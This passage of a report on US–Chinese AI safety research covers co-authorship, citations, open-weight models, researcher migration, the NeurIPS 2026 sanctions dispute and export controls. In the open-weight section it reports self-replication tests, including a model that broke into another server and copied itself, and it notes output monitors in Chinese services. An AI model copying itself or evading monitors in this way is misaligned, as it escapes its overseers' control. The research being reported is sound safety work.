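Zhang and colleagues find that China now publishes the most papers, while the United States still has more influence over the structure of the collaboration network. They think political decisions and industrial strategy increasingly shape who works with whom.

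Their third phase and the finding by Gallo and colleagues that the United States and China moved apart throughout those years can both be true, because the number of joint papers can peak even as it falls further below what the null model predicts. The fourth phase is harder to confirm. WIRED's two years of NeurIPS data show a small decline in the joint share and no collapse, but they cover one conference and begin only in 2024, so they would not show a split that happened in 2022 or 2023. Databases also add recent papers late, which can make a decline in the latest years look steeper than it is.

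A better test would apply Gallo and colleagues' method to papers from 2022 onwards. OpenAlex is free, and they have promised to release their code.

### Do joint papers have more influence?

If US–Chinese papers are unusually good, a decline in collaboration would harm science more than their small number would lead us to expect. In *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), AlShebli, Memon and colleagues examined whether such papers are more influential, using about 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021. They assigned each paper to the country of its last author, usually the supervisor, and measured influence by citations in the first two years.

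The researchers matched papers by year, team size and the last author's institution. Joint papers tend to have more authors, and those led from China more often come from a top institution, so a simple comparison of averages would be unfair. For example, they would compare a five-author paper led by a Tsinghua professor in 2019, with one American co-author, to another five-author Tsinghua paper from 2019 with no American author.

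Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than the papers they were matched with throughout the period. American-led papers with Chinese co-authors had no advantage in the first decade but a significant one in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other areas of computer science. It also remained when AlShebli and colleagues compared papers by the same last author, so it is unlikely to be explained by better professors collaborating more.

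Selection could still explain part of the result. Working across a twelve-hour time difference is inconvenient, so a professor may do it only for the most promising projects or with the most talented partners. The matching controls for the professor and team size, but not for the quality of the idea or the reputation of the other authors.

A foreign co-author may also bring a second audience. AlShebli and colleagues checked whether citations from researchers in the same country were inflating the figures, and the advantage remained after they removed those citations. But for American-led papers, they removed only citations from the United States. They still counted citations from China, which a Chinese co-author could attract through students, colleagues and talks at home even if the paper were no better.

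Conference reviewing provides some evidence against this explanation. A larger share of joint papers appeared at five leading AI conferences, where reviewers do not see the authors' names. But the comparison doesn't use acceptance rates, so researchers with foreign partners might get more papers in because they submit more of their work.

Chinese-led papers had even more influence when the partners were in India, South Korea, Australia, Britain or Canada than when they were in the United States. However, China was the best partner for the United States among the countries examined. AlShebli and colleagues suggest that America might therefore lose more than China from policies that discourage joint work, but they call this analysis exploratory. They also did not separate safety papers from the rest, so their results only indirectly support the idea that joint safety research would be better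 than separate research.

### Joint papers on AI safety

The most direct evidence on safety research comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which charts the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers by country and year. China overtook Britain as the leading partner in 2017 and has led since, but a large majority of American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

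The chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it shows who worked together before research on large language models came to dominate the field. China publishes more AI papers than any other country and the second most on safety, so it would probably rank high even if American researchers chose their partners at random. Its first place therefore doesn't show that safety researchers are especially close to China.

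The order is different in research on bias in AI, which ETO counts as safety research. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that the United States had 29 joint papers with Britain, 17 with Canada, 14 with Germany and 13 with China. China and Germany each had 60 papers in this collection, so 22% of the Chinese papers and 23% of the German ones had an American co-author. For Britain, which had 79 papers, the share was 37%. China had only 13 joint papers with the United States, so a few more or fewer would change how it compares with Germany.

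Newer and larger numbers on joint safety papers are available from ETO's cross-border dataset or its online Country Activity Tracker. Interpreting them requires knowing how common joint papers are in AI research overall. The National reports 46,000 joint AI papers, or about 4,600 a year, and the United States published about 44,000 AI papers a year from 2019 to 2024. Roughly one American AI paper in ten therefore had a Chinese co-author. If safety papers followed the same pattern, about 1,200 of the 11,829 American safety papers from that period would be joint papers with China, making up around 18% of China's safety papers.

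This benchmark is rough because the two sets of years do not match and ETO has changed its data. Still, an actual total far below 1,200 would suggest that safety researchers in the two countries are more isolated from each other than AI researchers in general, and a total well above it would suggest they are less isolated.

False positives could hide a difference of this kind, since they make up about 27% of the papers that ETO's classifier tags as safety research. If only 4% of genuine American safety papers had a Chinese co-author, compared with 10% of other American AI papers, the false positives would raise the measured rate for safety to 5.6%, and the gap would look smaller than it is. Reading the titles and abstracts of a few hundred joint papers would show how serious the problem is.

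For a full null model, ETO's table of country pairs is not enough. In a field as small as safety, its cut-off of 25 joint papers a year could remove most of the network. An analyst would do better to start from individual papers:

1. Take the papers in OpenAlex that ETO's separate monthly dataset marks as safety research.
2. Look up the countries of the authors' institutions, and decide whether to count Hong Kong as part of China.
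3. Count the joint papers for every pair of countries in each year.
4. Generate random networks with the same national totals, and compare the real US–Chinese number with the random ones.

The number of joint papers in a single year would be small, so several years may have to be combined. The count would also be worth repeating without researchers who list employers in both China and a Western country.

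None of this would measure collaboration on frontier safety separately, though the case for contact between rivals is probably strongest there. The easiest way to study it would be to start with Concordia AI's database, which gains so few papers each month that one person could look up every author's institution by hand.

### How a few people connect two communities

A count of joint papers does not measure how many people wrote them. A hundred papers could come from a hundred separate partnerships or from five busy laboratories, and collaboration would be much easier to disrupt in the second case.

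Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied this problem for two fields instead of two countries. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed, based on the keywords in their papers. They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

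They found a homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six co-author links joined members of the same group. If there were only two groups of equal size and people chose co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about 50%. Longer chains of co-authors also connected the two fields less often than chance would predict. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-author steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

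The connections that do exist depend on a small number of people. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each such pair. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88%. (The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) Removing the 200 authors with the most co-authors raised homophily to 89.7%.

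Most of the concentration in these percentages has nothing to do with the divide between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. In almost any co-authorship network, a few prolific people connect most of the others.

The same tests would work for countries, with "United States" and "China" as the labels, and there is good reason to expect that a small group matters there too. AlShebli and colleagues compared AI scientists who had moved between the two countries with similar scientists who had not. Among scientists in China, those who had come from the United States had American co-authors on 54% of their papers, compared with 3% for the others. Among scientists in the United States, those who had come from China had Chinese co-authors on 42% of their papers, compared with 1.5% for the others.

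Some of that difference reflects who chooses to move, since a scientist with many American friends is more likely to go to America. But ten years after moving to China, scientists still had American co-authors on about 36% of their papers, down from 57% just after the move. For those who moved to the United States, the share of papers with Chinese co-authors rose from 45% to 51%.

Many joint papers probably begin with a student and a supervisor. A NeurIPS spokesperson told WIRED that such partnerships often continue long after the student has left the university. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that more than 75% of US–Chinese AI papers after 2018 had a Chinese first author, and the first author is usually the junior researcher. If fewer Chinese students go to American universities, the number of joint papers may fall only after some years, because earlier graduates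 would keep writing with their old professors.

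## How methods cross borders without joint papers

Distance affects whom scientists co-author with far more than whom they cite. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared co-authorship with citation across 39 million papers in all sciences from 2000 to 2022. The estimated effect of distance in reducing international co-authorship rose over time from 0.37 to 0.48, while its effect on international citations never went much above 0.02. Other things being equal, a scientist in Beijing is therefore more likely to co-author with someone in Seoul than in Boston, but about equally likely to cite either.

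Citations record only one kind of learning. Safety methods also travel inside datasets and open-weight models, and with people who change jobs.

### Papers and datasets

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024 by a group led by David Dalrymple, proposes building an AI system around three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system will meet the specification, ideally by mathematical proof. For an AI that runs a power grid, the specification might forbid any action that could cut off a hospital.

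Sixteen months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory's position paper *R²AI* cited this work in its opening paragraph, as Labenz points out on The Cognitive Revolution. The citation shows that the idea had reached one of China's most important laboratories, but not that the laboratory adopted it. *R²AI* proposes repeated simulated attacks and further training rather than a proof made in advance. In citation data, its citation would count the same as one from a paper that used the Western method throughout.

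A clearer case of reuse went the other way, from China to the United States. The Allen Institute tested its WildGuard safety tool on two Peking University datasets. Safety datasets contain their makers' judgements about which answers are harmful, so the American researchers relied partly on a Chinese team's view of what a safety tool should catch.

Data can also stay in use abroad after its makers restrict or withdraw it. Duke University withdrew a set of videos for tracking people across several cameras because the researchers had filmed students without their consent. *One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers in China kept using it. A collection of dangerous questions and answers would be just as hard to take out of use.

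Similar work in two countries does not prove that either side learned from the other. In July 2026, the company AE Studio and Anthropic published GRAM, a training method that lets an operator control access to particular abilities of a model. That same month, Labenz saw the unpublished Chinese work on confining dangerous abilities to removable parts of a model, and considered it essentially the same idea. The Chinese team may have developed it independently, or may have drawn on gradient routing, the method GRAM builds on, which had been public since October 2024. Without a paper, there is no reference list to check.

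### Open-weight models

Users of a closed model can do little more than send it text and read the reply. Someone with the weights can record what happens inside the model, change it, retrain it, and repeat the experiment after the developer has replaced it with a newer version. The Peking University group needed this access to measure how quickly bad examples undo good behaviour. Fudan's self-replication tests also needed it, because an agent can't copy a model whose weights it can't access.

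The Fudan researchers used one American model and one Chinese one. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, has since done similar work with a Chinese open-weight model. According to Labenz, the model in Palisade's demonstration broke into another server, copied itself there and got the copy running. Both teams could study a rival country's technology without a joint project or the developer's help. The developers also get a free test of their products.

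WIRED's analysis of NeurIPS 2025 gives some idea of how common such borrowing is in AI research generally. Meta's Llama models were a key element of 106 papers with Chinese authors, and Alibaba's Qwen models appeared in 63 papers with American authors. If China had about 2,400 papers at the conference and the United States 1,800, as estimated earlier from author numbers, these were roughly 4% of the Chinese papers and 3.5% of the American ones.

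Both counts are probably too low. WIRED found the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in only 292 papers with Chinese authors, or about 12%. Far more than 12% of AI papers use transformers in some way, so the search must have missed many papers or counted only those in which the design was prominent. But the figures may overstate borrowing by outsiders, because some of the 63 Qwen papers could be among the 141 that American and Chinese researchers wrote together, where the Chinese co-authors may have chosen the model.

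Chinese models have been gaining users in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) found in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many American start-ups were building on Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi because of their performance and low cost. Qwen had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Downloads can outnumber users because one automated system may download the same model many times.

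The strongest open models are free to download, but their size limits their usefulness to safety researchers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most university laboratories can provide. Much of the work on open models therefore has to use smaller ones, and the results may not hold for the largest.

### Where researchers train and work

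People who move between countries can bring knowledge that nobody has written down. The most recent figures on where AI researchers study and work come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. It covers more than 10,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors, about 40% of the total, and defines a person's country of origin as the one where they earned their first degree.

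| Authors at NeurIPS | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese graduates in the United States for each American graduate in China | 46 | 30 |

The 2022 sample was much smaller, so differences of a few percentage points may mean little, but China's 14-point gain is too large to dismiss. Very little of it came from foreigners. If 57% of all authors are Chinese graduates and 69% of those graduates work in China, then Chinese graduates working in China make up 39% of all authors. China's total share is 41%, so people who took their first degree elsewhere account for only about two points.

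Few Chinese researchers who were already established in the United States have returned to China. Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on 100 who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and were working or studying for doctorates at American institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. China's growth seems to come mainly from younger people who never left.

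Sheehan and Zhuang give the better estimate of how many researchers return, because they started with people in America and tracked who left. A June 2026 Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek appears to contradict their finding. Among researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers and had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. But the study started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, a group that would rarely include a researcher who had stayed in California.

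Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, 145 (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China. This group included ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers in the data. The 80 authors who had spent time at an American institution were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. A Chinese company can evidently staff much of a leading AI project with people who have no foreign training, though it still gets some of its most accomplished people from abroad.

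A few returnees can have a large effect. Sheehan and Zhuang's ten returnees include two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot later removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Yang's career record can't show whether anything he learned at Carnegie Mellon influenced that decision.

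Citations also can't show conclusively how methods cross borders. Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who had moved abroad once and compared them with similar scientists who had stayed. The movers soon wrote mostly with people in their new country, but their citation patterns changed only slightly. One explanation is that scientists already read foreign papers before they move, so moving mainly gives them practical knowledge and personal contact, which reference lists barely reflect.

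Across all fields, more scientists are returning to China. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) counts 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022, with more than half of the total coming from the United States. Travel out of China may get harder for AI specialists. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was restricting travel by AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

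None of these counts separates safety researchers from other scientists, and there are reasons to expect the two groups to differ. A Chinese graduate who wanted to work for an independent safety organisation has had to stay abroad, because China has almost none. But Chinese universities now have many more safety groups for graduates to join. The known cases, such as the European professor joining Tsinghua's safety hub, are too few to show which factor matters more. Tracing the careers of researchers in Concordia AI's database would be a good way to start finding out.

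### Who reads whom

People who follow both communities often say that Chinese safety researchers read Western work closely and that few Westerners do the same with Chinese work. During a visit in July 2026, for example, senior staff at a large Chinese technology company told Labenz that they use an AI agent to survey American discussion of AI safety and write them a daily report. Labenz knew of nothing similar in the United States and thinks ideas have mostly flowed from West to East.

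This is still one person's account of a two-week trip. Labenz agreed not to identify the people and companies, so nobody else can find out what the company does with its daily reports. Hosts meeting an American podcaster interested in AI safety also had a reason to emphasise their own interest in it. Labenz heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western scheme to hold the country back, but met nobody who seemed to believe this, which suggests the people Labenz met were more sympathetic to AI safety than average.

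Using a model that accounts for distance and how much each city publishes, Wu and colleagues found that Chinese scientists were far more inclined to cite American work than the reverse. American scientists showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research. Other countries have favoured China over the United States as a research partner since about 2010, but they also cite Chinese papers less than the model predicts.

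Zhao and colleagues examined 1,792 papers from the AI conference NeurIPS, published from 2012 to 2021. In the Chinese papers, 34% of citations were to American work and 21% were to Chinese work. In the American papers, 9% of citations were to Chinese work. Some of this imbalance exists because American researchers had published much more of the earlier work that a paper from those years would need to cite.

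Zhao and colleagues conclude instead that American and Chinese researchers neglect each other's work. American papers made up 60% of their sample but received 34% of Chinese citations, while Chinese papers made up 34% of the sample but received 9% of American citations. However, the sample contains far too many Chinese papers, since Chinese institutions had only 17.5% of NeurIPS papers in 2021 and 13.6% the year before. The researchers had to drop 4,038 of 9,460 papers because a Chinese database had no information on their authors, and they also removed large company laboratories such as Google's. The neglect of Chinese work was therefore probably milder than the gap between 34% and 9% implies.

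A country that publishes a lot can also seem neglected by foreign researchers when it isn't. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) distinguishes two measures. The home reference rate is the share of a country's references that go to its own papers, and it depends only on what that country's researchers choose to cite. The home citing rate is the share of citations to a country's papers that come from within the country, so it also depends on what foreign researchers cite. If Chinese researchers write a quarter of the world's AI papers and everyone ignores nationality when choosing references, about a quarter of the citations to Chinese papers will still come from China.

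The volume of Chinese papers probably isn't the whole explanation, though. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* found that Chinese AI papers got half or less of their citations from abroad, while American papers got more than half. The collection it studied had 14% more American papers than Chinese ones, so a larger Chinese output can't explain the difference there.

Patents show a similar imbalance. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) finds that Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. The gap is widest in algorithms and data-heavy fields, which are closer to most safety research than hardware is. But the pattern may not extend to safety methods, because many of them are free for anyone to use rather than owned through patents.

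Language is only part of the reason. The Chinese papers at NeurIPS are in English, and American laboratories employ thousands of researchers who could read papers written in Chinese. Reputation and social habits probably matter too. Zhao and colleagues describe Chinese and Western researchers eating in separate groups at conferences, and a prominent professor who told students to skip talks by Chinese authors. They also found methods that were popular almost entirely within one region, such as Deep Forests, a technique from Nanjing University that had more than 600 citations, mostly from China. A Chinese safety paper could likewise have many citations but few Western readers.

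These figures describe science or AI in general. The same comparison for safety would need the reference lists of the papers ETO tags as safety research, sorted by country and year. If Western safety researchers cite Chinese papers as rarely as American scientists in general do, they may be repeating experiments that Chinese groups have already published.

### What papers and weights leave out

Open weights do not include a company's guardrails. Labenz explains that in a Chinese AI service, a separate monitor often cuts off answers the model would otherwise give. A foreign researcher who downloads the model can't see how well that monitor works. Chinese developers have the same difficulty with OpenAI and Anthropic. They can read about a monitor's design, but they don't have the records of what attackers tried, which harmless requests it blocked by mistake, and how staff adjusted it.

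Training details are also hard to recover. To repeat Moonshot's experiment, another company would need to know which documents and practice tasks Moonshot removed, and the finished weights don't contain that list. Someone who worked on the project could explain what was removed, which is one reason companies value experienced staff and try to stop them from taking secrets to a rival.

The most dangerous gap may be in knowledge of accidents and near misses. Labenz suspects that some Chinese start-ups feel safe releasing a model because American companies offered similar abilities a year earlier and nothing terrible happened. Meta seems to have reasoned similarly about its early Llama models. The argument works only if the American companies report their serious incidents. It also has the same weakness as Moonshot's limit on hacking ability, which is that open-weight developers cannot monitor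 users and cut them off the way closed-model companies can.

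## Conference rules, sanctions and export controls

Researchers at a conference can ask each other about what papers leave out, such as methods that failed. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a rule that would have excluded many Chinese companies. They withdrew it after four days and blamed a legal mix-up, but by then Chinese scientific bodies had called for a boycott.

### What researchers get from a conference

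Conference peer review is a form of exchange between researchers. Reviewers read unpublished papers without knowing who wrote them, so a safety researcher in Shanghai may get detailed criticism from someone in Toronto they will never meet. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions for its 2025 conference and accepted about a quarter of them, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

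KrASIA reports that about 25,000 people attended the conference that year, more than six times as many as in 2015. Companies go there to hire. ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor, and the recruiters at its booth spoke English and Chinese.

An accepted paper can also decide a Chinese academic's promotion. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional body, grades international conferences, and universities use the grades in promotions and performance reviews, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). The CCF can therefore make a conference less attractive by lowering its grade, without forbidding anyone to take part.

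The conferences depend on China too. Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor to NeurIPS in 2025, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). Mainland China accounted for about 44% of the contribution from the top 50 institutions at ICLR in 2026, the South China Morning Post reports.

### Four days in March 2026

The NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers, published on 23 March, linked to a search tool from the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The foundation that runs the conference is based in California and must obey American sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. In earlier years, Baptista reported for Reuters, the conference had turned away only institutions on the SDN list, the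 Treasury's list of people and entities with whom Americans may not deal.

The tool's database lists dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China understood the rule to also cover their collaborators. Under that reading, a Tsinghua student with one co-author at such a company could not have submitted their joint paper.

The CCF responded on 25 March by urging Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its recommended list, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Some researchers outside China also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed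 institution, refused to review. At least six scholars publicly turned down posts as area chairs, who oversee reviews for a group of papers, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026).

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential government-affiliated body, stopped taking applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. Under CAST's *Statement* (2026), researchers who apply for its projects can no longer list NeurIPS 2026 papers among their main achievements. But the statement also commits CAST to recognising a paper's influence if the relevant Chinese society has assessed it fairly, which most news reports left out. The statement does not bind universities or other funders.

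NeurIPS reversed the rule later that day. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said the corrected policy matched those of other large computing societies. The correction left authors with little guidance, since version V2026.3 of the NeurIPS handbook has only one line on which institutions are eligible and refers readers to State Department guidelines, although the Treasury keeps the SDN list.

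### After the apology

The Wire China reported on 19 April that CAST was keeping its position even though NeurIPS had changed its own. CAST's measures name only the 2026 conference, so they will lapse unless CAST extends them to later years.

Authors had until May to submit, so Chinese researchers had more than a month to decide whether to do so. One told The Wire China that the choice was difficult, partly because co-authors in other regions and companies had different priorities. A former NeurIPS area chair said that many colleagues had decided against submitting because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. CAST and other national bodies also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how they could become more competitive.

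These accounts come from a few people, most of them anonymous, in the first weeks after the dispute. Later signs suggest that the break was far from complete. The organising committee that NeurIPS lists on its website includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group. Liu Tieyan, who heads the Beijing Zhongguancun Academy, was due to give the first invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), Liu is the first scholar employed at a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an individual invited talk at the main venue. (Zhou Lidong of Microsoft Research Asia spoke in 2024, but for an American company's laboratory.)

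NeurIPS opens on 6 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how many Chinese researchers will attend. In the autumn it reopened general registration for the places left in Sydney and Atlanta, but this is little evidence about Chinese attendance because the conference has three sites this year.

### The IEEE and Huawei in 2019

A similar dispute broke out seven years earlier. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York that publishes many journals, then told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, though they could still submit their own.

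The IEEE worried that sending an unpublished manuscript to a Huawei engineer for review might count as exporting technology to Huawei, since reviewers see papers months before the public does. Chinese academics protested, a Peking University professor resigned from IEEE editorial boards, and the CCF suspended cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. Within days, the Commerce Department clarified the rules and the IEEE lifted its restriction on Huawei reviewers.

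In both cases an American organisation went further than the law required, and Chinese societies withdrew their labour in response. Such mistakes are likely to recur because the Treasury can fine an organisation for breaking sanctions even by accident, but a conference that turns away too many authors breaks no sanctions law. Protest gives organisations a reason to avoid excess caution, which may be why both backed down so fast.

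Regulators have also gone too far. OFAC once ruled that journals needed government permission to edit papers by researchers in countries under trade embargoes. According to The Transmitter, OFAC reversed the ruling in 2004, and IEEE journals could continue to review and copy-edit papers from Iran, Cuba and Sudan.

### What the American lists forbid

News reports often call all of these lists "sanctions" or "blacklists", but they restrict different things.

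| List | Kept by | What it restricts | Effect on an ordinary conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN list | Treasury | Almost all dealings with US persons, who must also freeze any assets they hold | Conferences under US law usually reject it |
| Chinese military-industrial companies list | Treasury | Buying and selling the companies' shares and other securities | None |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Sending the listed party goods, software or technology covered by US export rules without a licence | None, if the authors mean to publish |

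The list of military-industrial companies probably explains the NeurIPS mistake. Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk are not on the SDN list, but the Treasury added all four to the military-industrial list in 2021, and OFAC's search tool covers both. The military-industrial list restricts who may buy shares in these companies, but because of the mistake, NeurIPS nearly refused to review their research.

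The SDN list is much stricter. It also covers unlisted companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. American law exempts "information or informational materials" from most sanctions, so anyone may read a finished paper by a listed institute. But OFAC has interpreted the exemption narrowly, and it may not cover services such as substantial editing. Conferences therefore tend to consider it too risky to review a listed institution's paper or include it in the programme. Machine Heart reported in *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, based on a social-media post, that ICLR withdrew a paper it had accepted for a talk because the work came from a sanctioned Russian institute.

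### Why published research is mostly free to travel

US export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. An American engineer who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague in Shanghai has exported it. If the colleague is a Chinese citizen working in California, the law usually still treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export.

The rules exempt anything already public, including papers, software and model weights that anyone can download, except some encryption software. They also exempt manuscripts that authors send to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or the organisers of open conferences, as long as the authors intend the work to become public if accepted. This is why a Huawei employee may review an IEEE paper. Fundamental research is also exempt, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which the researchers have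 accepted no secrecy restrictions.

If a group at Berkeley and a group at Tsinghua develop a new way of testing whether models lie, and plan to post the paper and the code, they can discuss the work freely while they do it. The exemption for research intended for publication no longer applies if a company pays for the project on condition that it can keep the results secret. The exemption also does not cover equipment, so the Berkeley group would have to consider the chip controls before shipping advanced AI chips to its partners.

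This is a problem for safety research because the results that researchers have the best reasons to keep private lose the exemption. A team that finds a reliable way to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a chatbot should probably tell only the developer. Sending most such information to an ordinary Chinese company would still not require a licence. But Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, and licence requirements for listed parties typically cover even technology that is otherwise uncontrolled. An American who wanted to warn Zhipu privately about a flaw in its safeguards would be wise to consult a lawyer first, although posting the flaw online would be legally simpler and much more dangerous.

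Access to closed models depends more on company policy than on export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also excluded Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. These restrictions make it harder for Chinese researchers to repeat American safety tests on the American models. Some outside testing is still possible, and Concordia AI's risk monitor in Beijing includes both companies' models.

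The Wire China reports that the US government has restricted joint research with Chinese entities, especially in advanced AI. A project can therefore comply with export rules and still violate a funder's or university's conditions.

### Chinese controls

China also has export controls, and in August 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation, to the list of technologies that companies need permission to export. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok, whose value depends heavily on its recommendation algorithm.

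Reports of further Chinese export controls on AI followed in October 2026. For safety researchers, the most important question is whether any such controls exempt published papers and open weights, as the American rules do. Controls on trade secrets would change little, because companies rarely share them with foreign researchers. Foreign safety researchers would lose more if the controls covered weights, because they could no longer experiment on the newest Chinese models.

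Reported limits on foreign travel by AI staff at private Chinese companies could also matter for safety, because these employees know things about training and safeguards that university researchers do not.

### Visas

A researcher with an accepted paper may still be unable to present it. The AI conference IJCAI met in Bremen in August 2026 with 669 people registered from China, two more than from Germany, but Leiphone's reporter saw far fewer Chinese participants there. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the absence to strict officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many visa applications. The organisers had not counted attendance, so the number of absent registrants is unknown.

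The refusals had nothing to do with American sanctions, but the United States has added barriers of its own. A 2020 presidential order bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to the Chinese military. Researchers from other countries have trouble too. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because American visas are hard to get.

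Holding NeurIPS in Sydney or Paris helps people who cannot enter the United States, but US sanctions still apply because the NeurIPS Foundation is an American organisation. Some critics therefore want the foundation itself to move abroad.

### Barriers that block and barriers that deter

The SDN rule fully excludes the few institutions it covers but has almost no effect on Chinese AI research as a whole. NeurIPS applied it in 2025, the year Chinese institutions became the conference's largest contributors. The broader March 2026 rule would have done much more harm, but it was withdrawn before the paper deadline.

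Visa refusals seem to reduce meetings much more than publications. Chinese authors had 541 papers accepted at IJCAI, more than authors from any other country. Foreign readers will still see their results, but fewer of these researchers got to talk to those readers.

The CCF's grades may also influence authors less than the boycott suggested. After the CCF lowered IJCAI from A to B, authors in China still submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. Leiphone concludes that people overestimate the grades' influence. This is plausible, but some authors may have started their papers before they heard of the change, and the number might have been higher with an A. A lower grade is also a much weaker signal than a public call to boycott.

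Fear is the hardest barrier to measure, because nobody records the talks that professors decide not to give. Ren Mengye of New York University, communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should speak at Chinese universities. A computer scientist at a leading public university in the United States said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. WIRED found 141 joint US-Chinese papers at NeurIPS 2025, so Ren's description of collaboration between the two countries as almost non-existent is too pessimistic.

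An analyst could estimate the boycott's effect by comparing the change in China's share of accepted papers from 2025 to 2026 at NeurIPS with the change at ICLR, which had chosen its 2026 papers before the dispute began. If the share fell at NeurIPS but not at ICLR, the boycott probably had an effect. The comparison would be harder for safety papers alone, because there are few of them. It would also be worth checking whether any missing papers had gone to another conference.

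## Safety research in Russia

Researchers at Russian institutions published 560 papers at the leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2025, according to a study by the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university. Channel Five's *Россия вошла в тройку стран БРИКС по числу исследований в сфере ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia ranked 20th in the world and third, behind China and India, in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The study covers AI of all kinds, and there is much less evidence on Russian safety papers.

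### At most 931 safety papers

Russia does not appear in any of the Emerging Technology Observatory's tables, which each list only the ten leading countries. For 2019 to 2024, Japan ranks tenth in safety papers, with 931, and South Korea ranks tenth in papers among the most-cited 10%, with 99. Russia's figures can be no higher than these and may be far lower.

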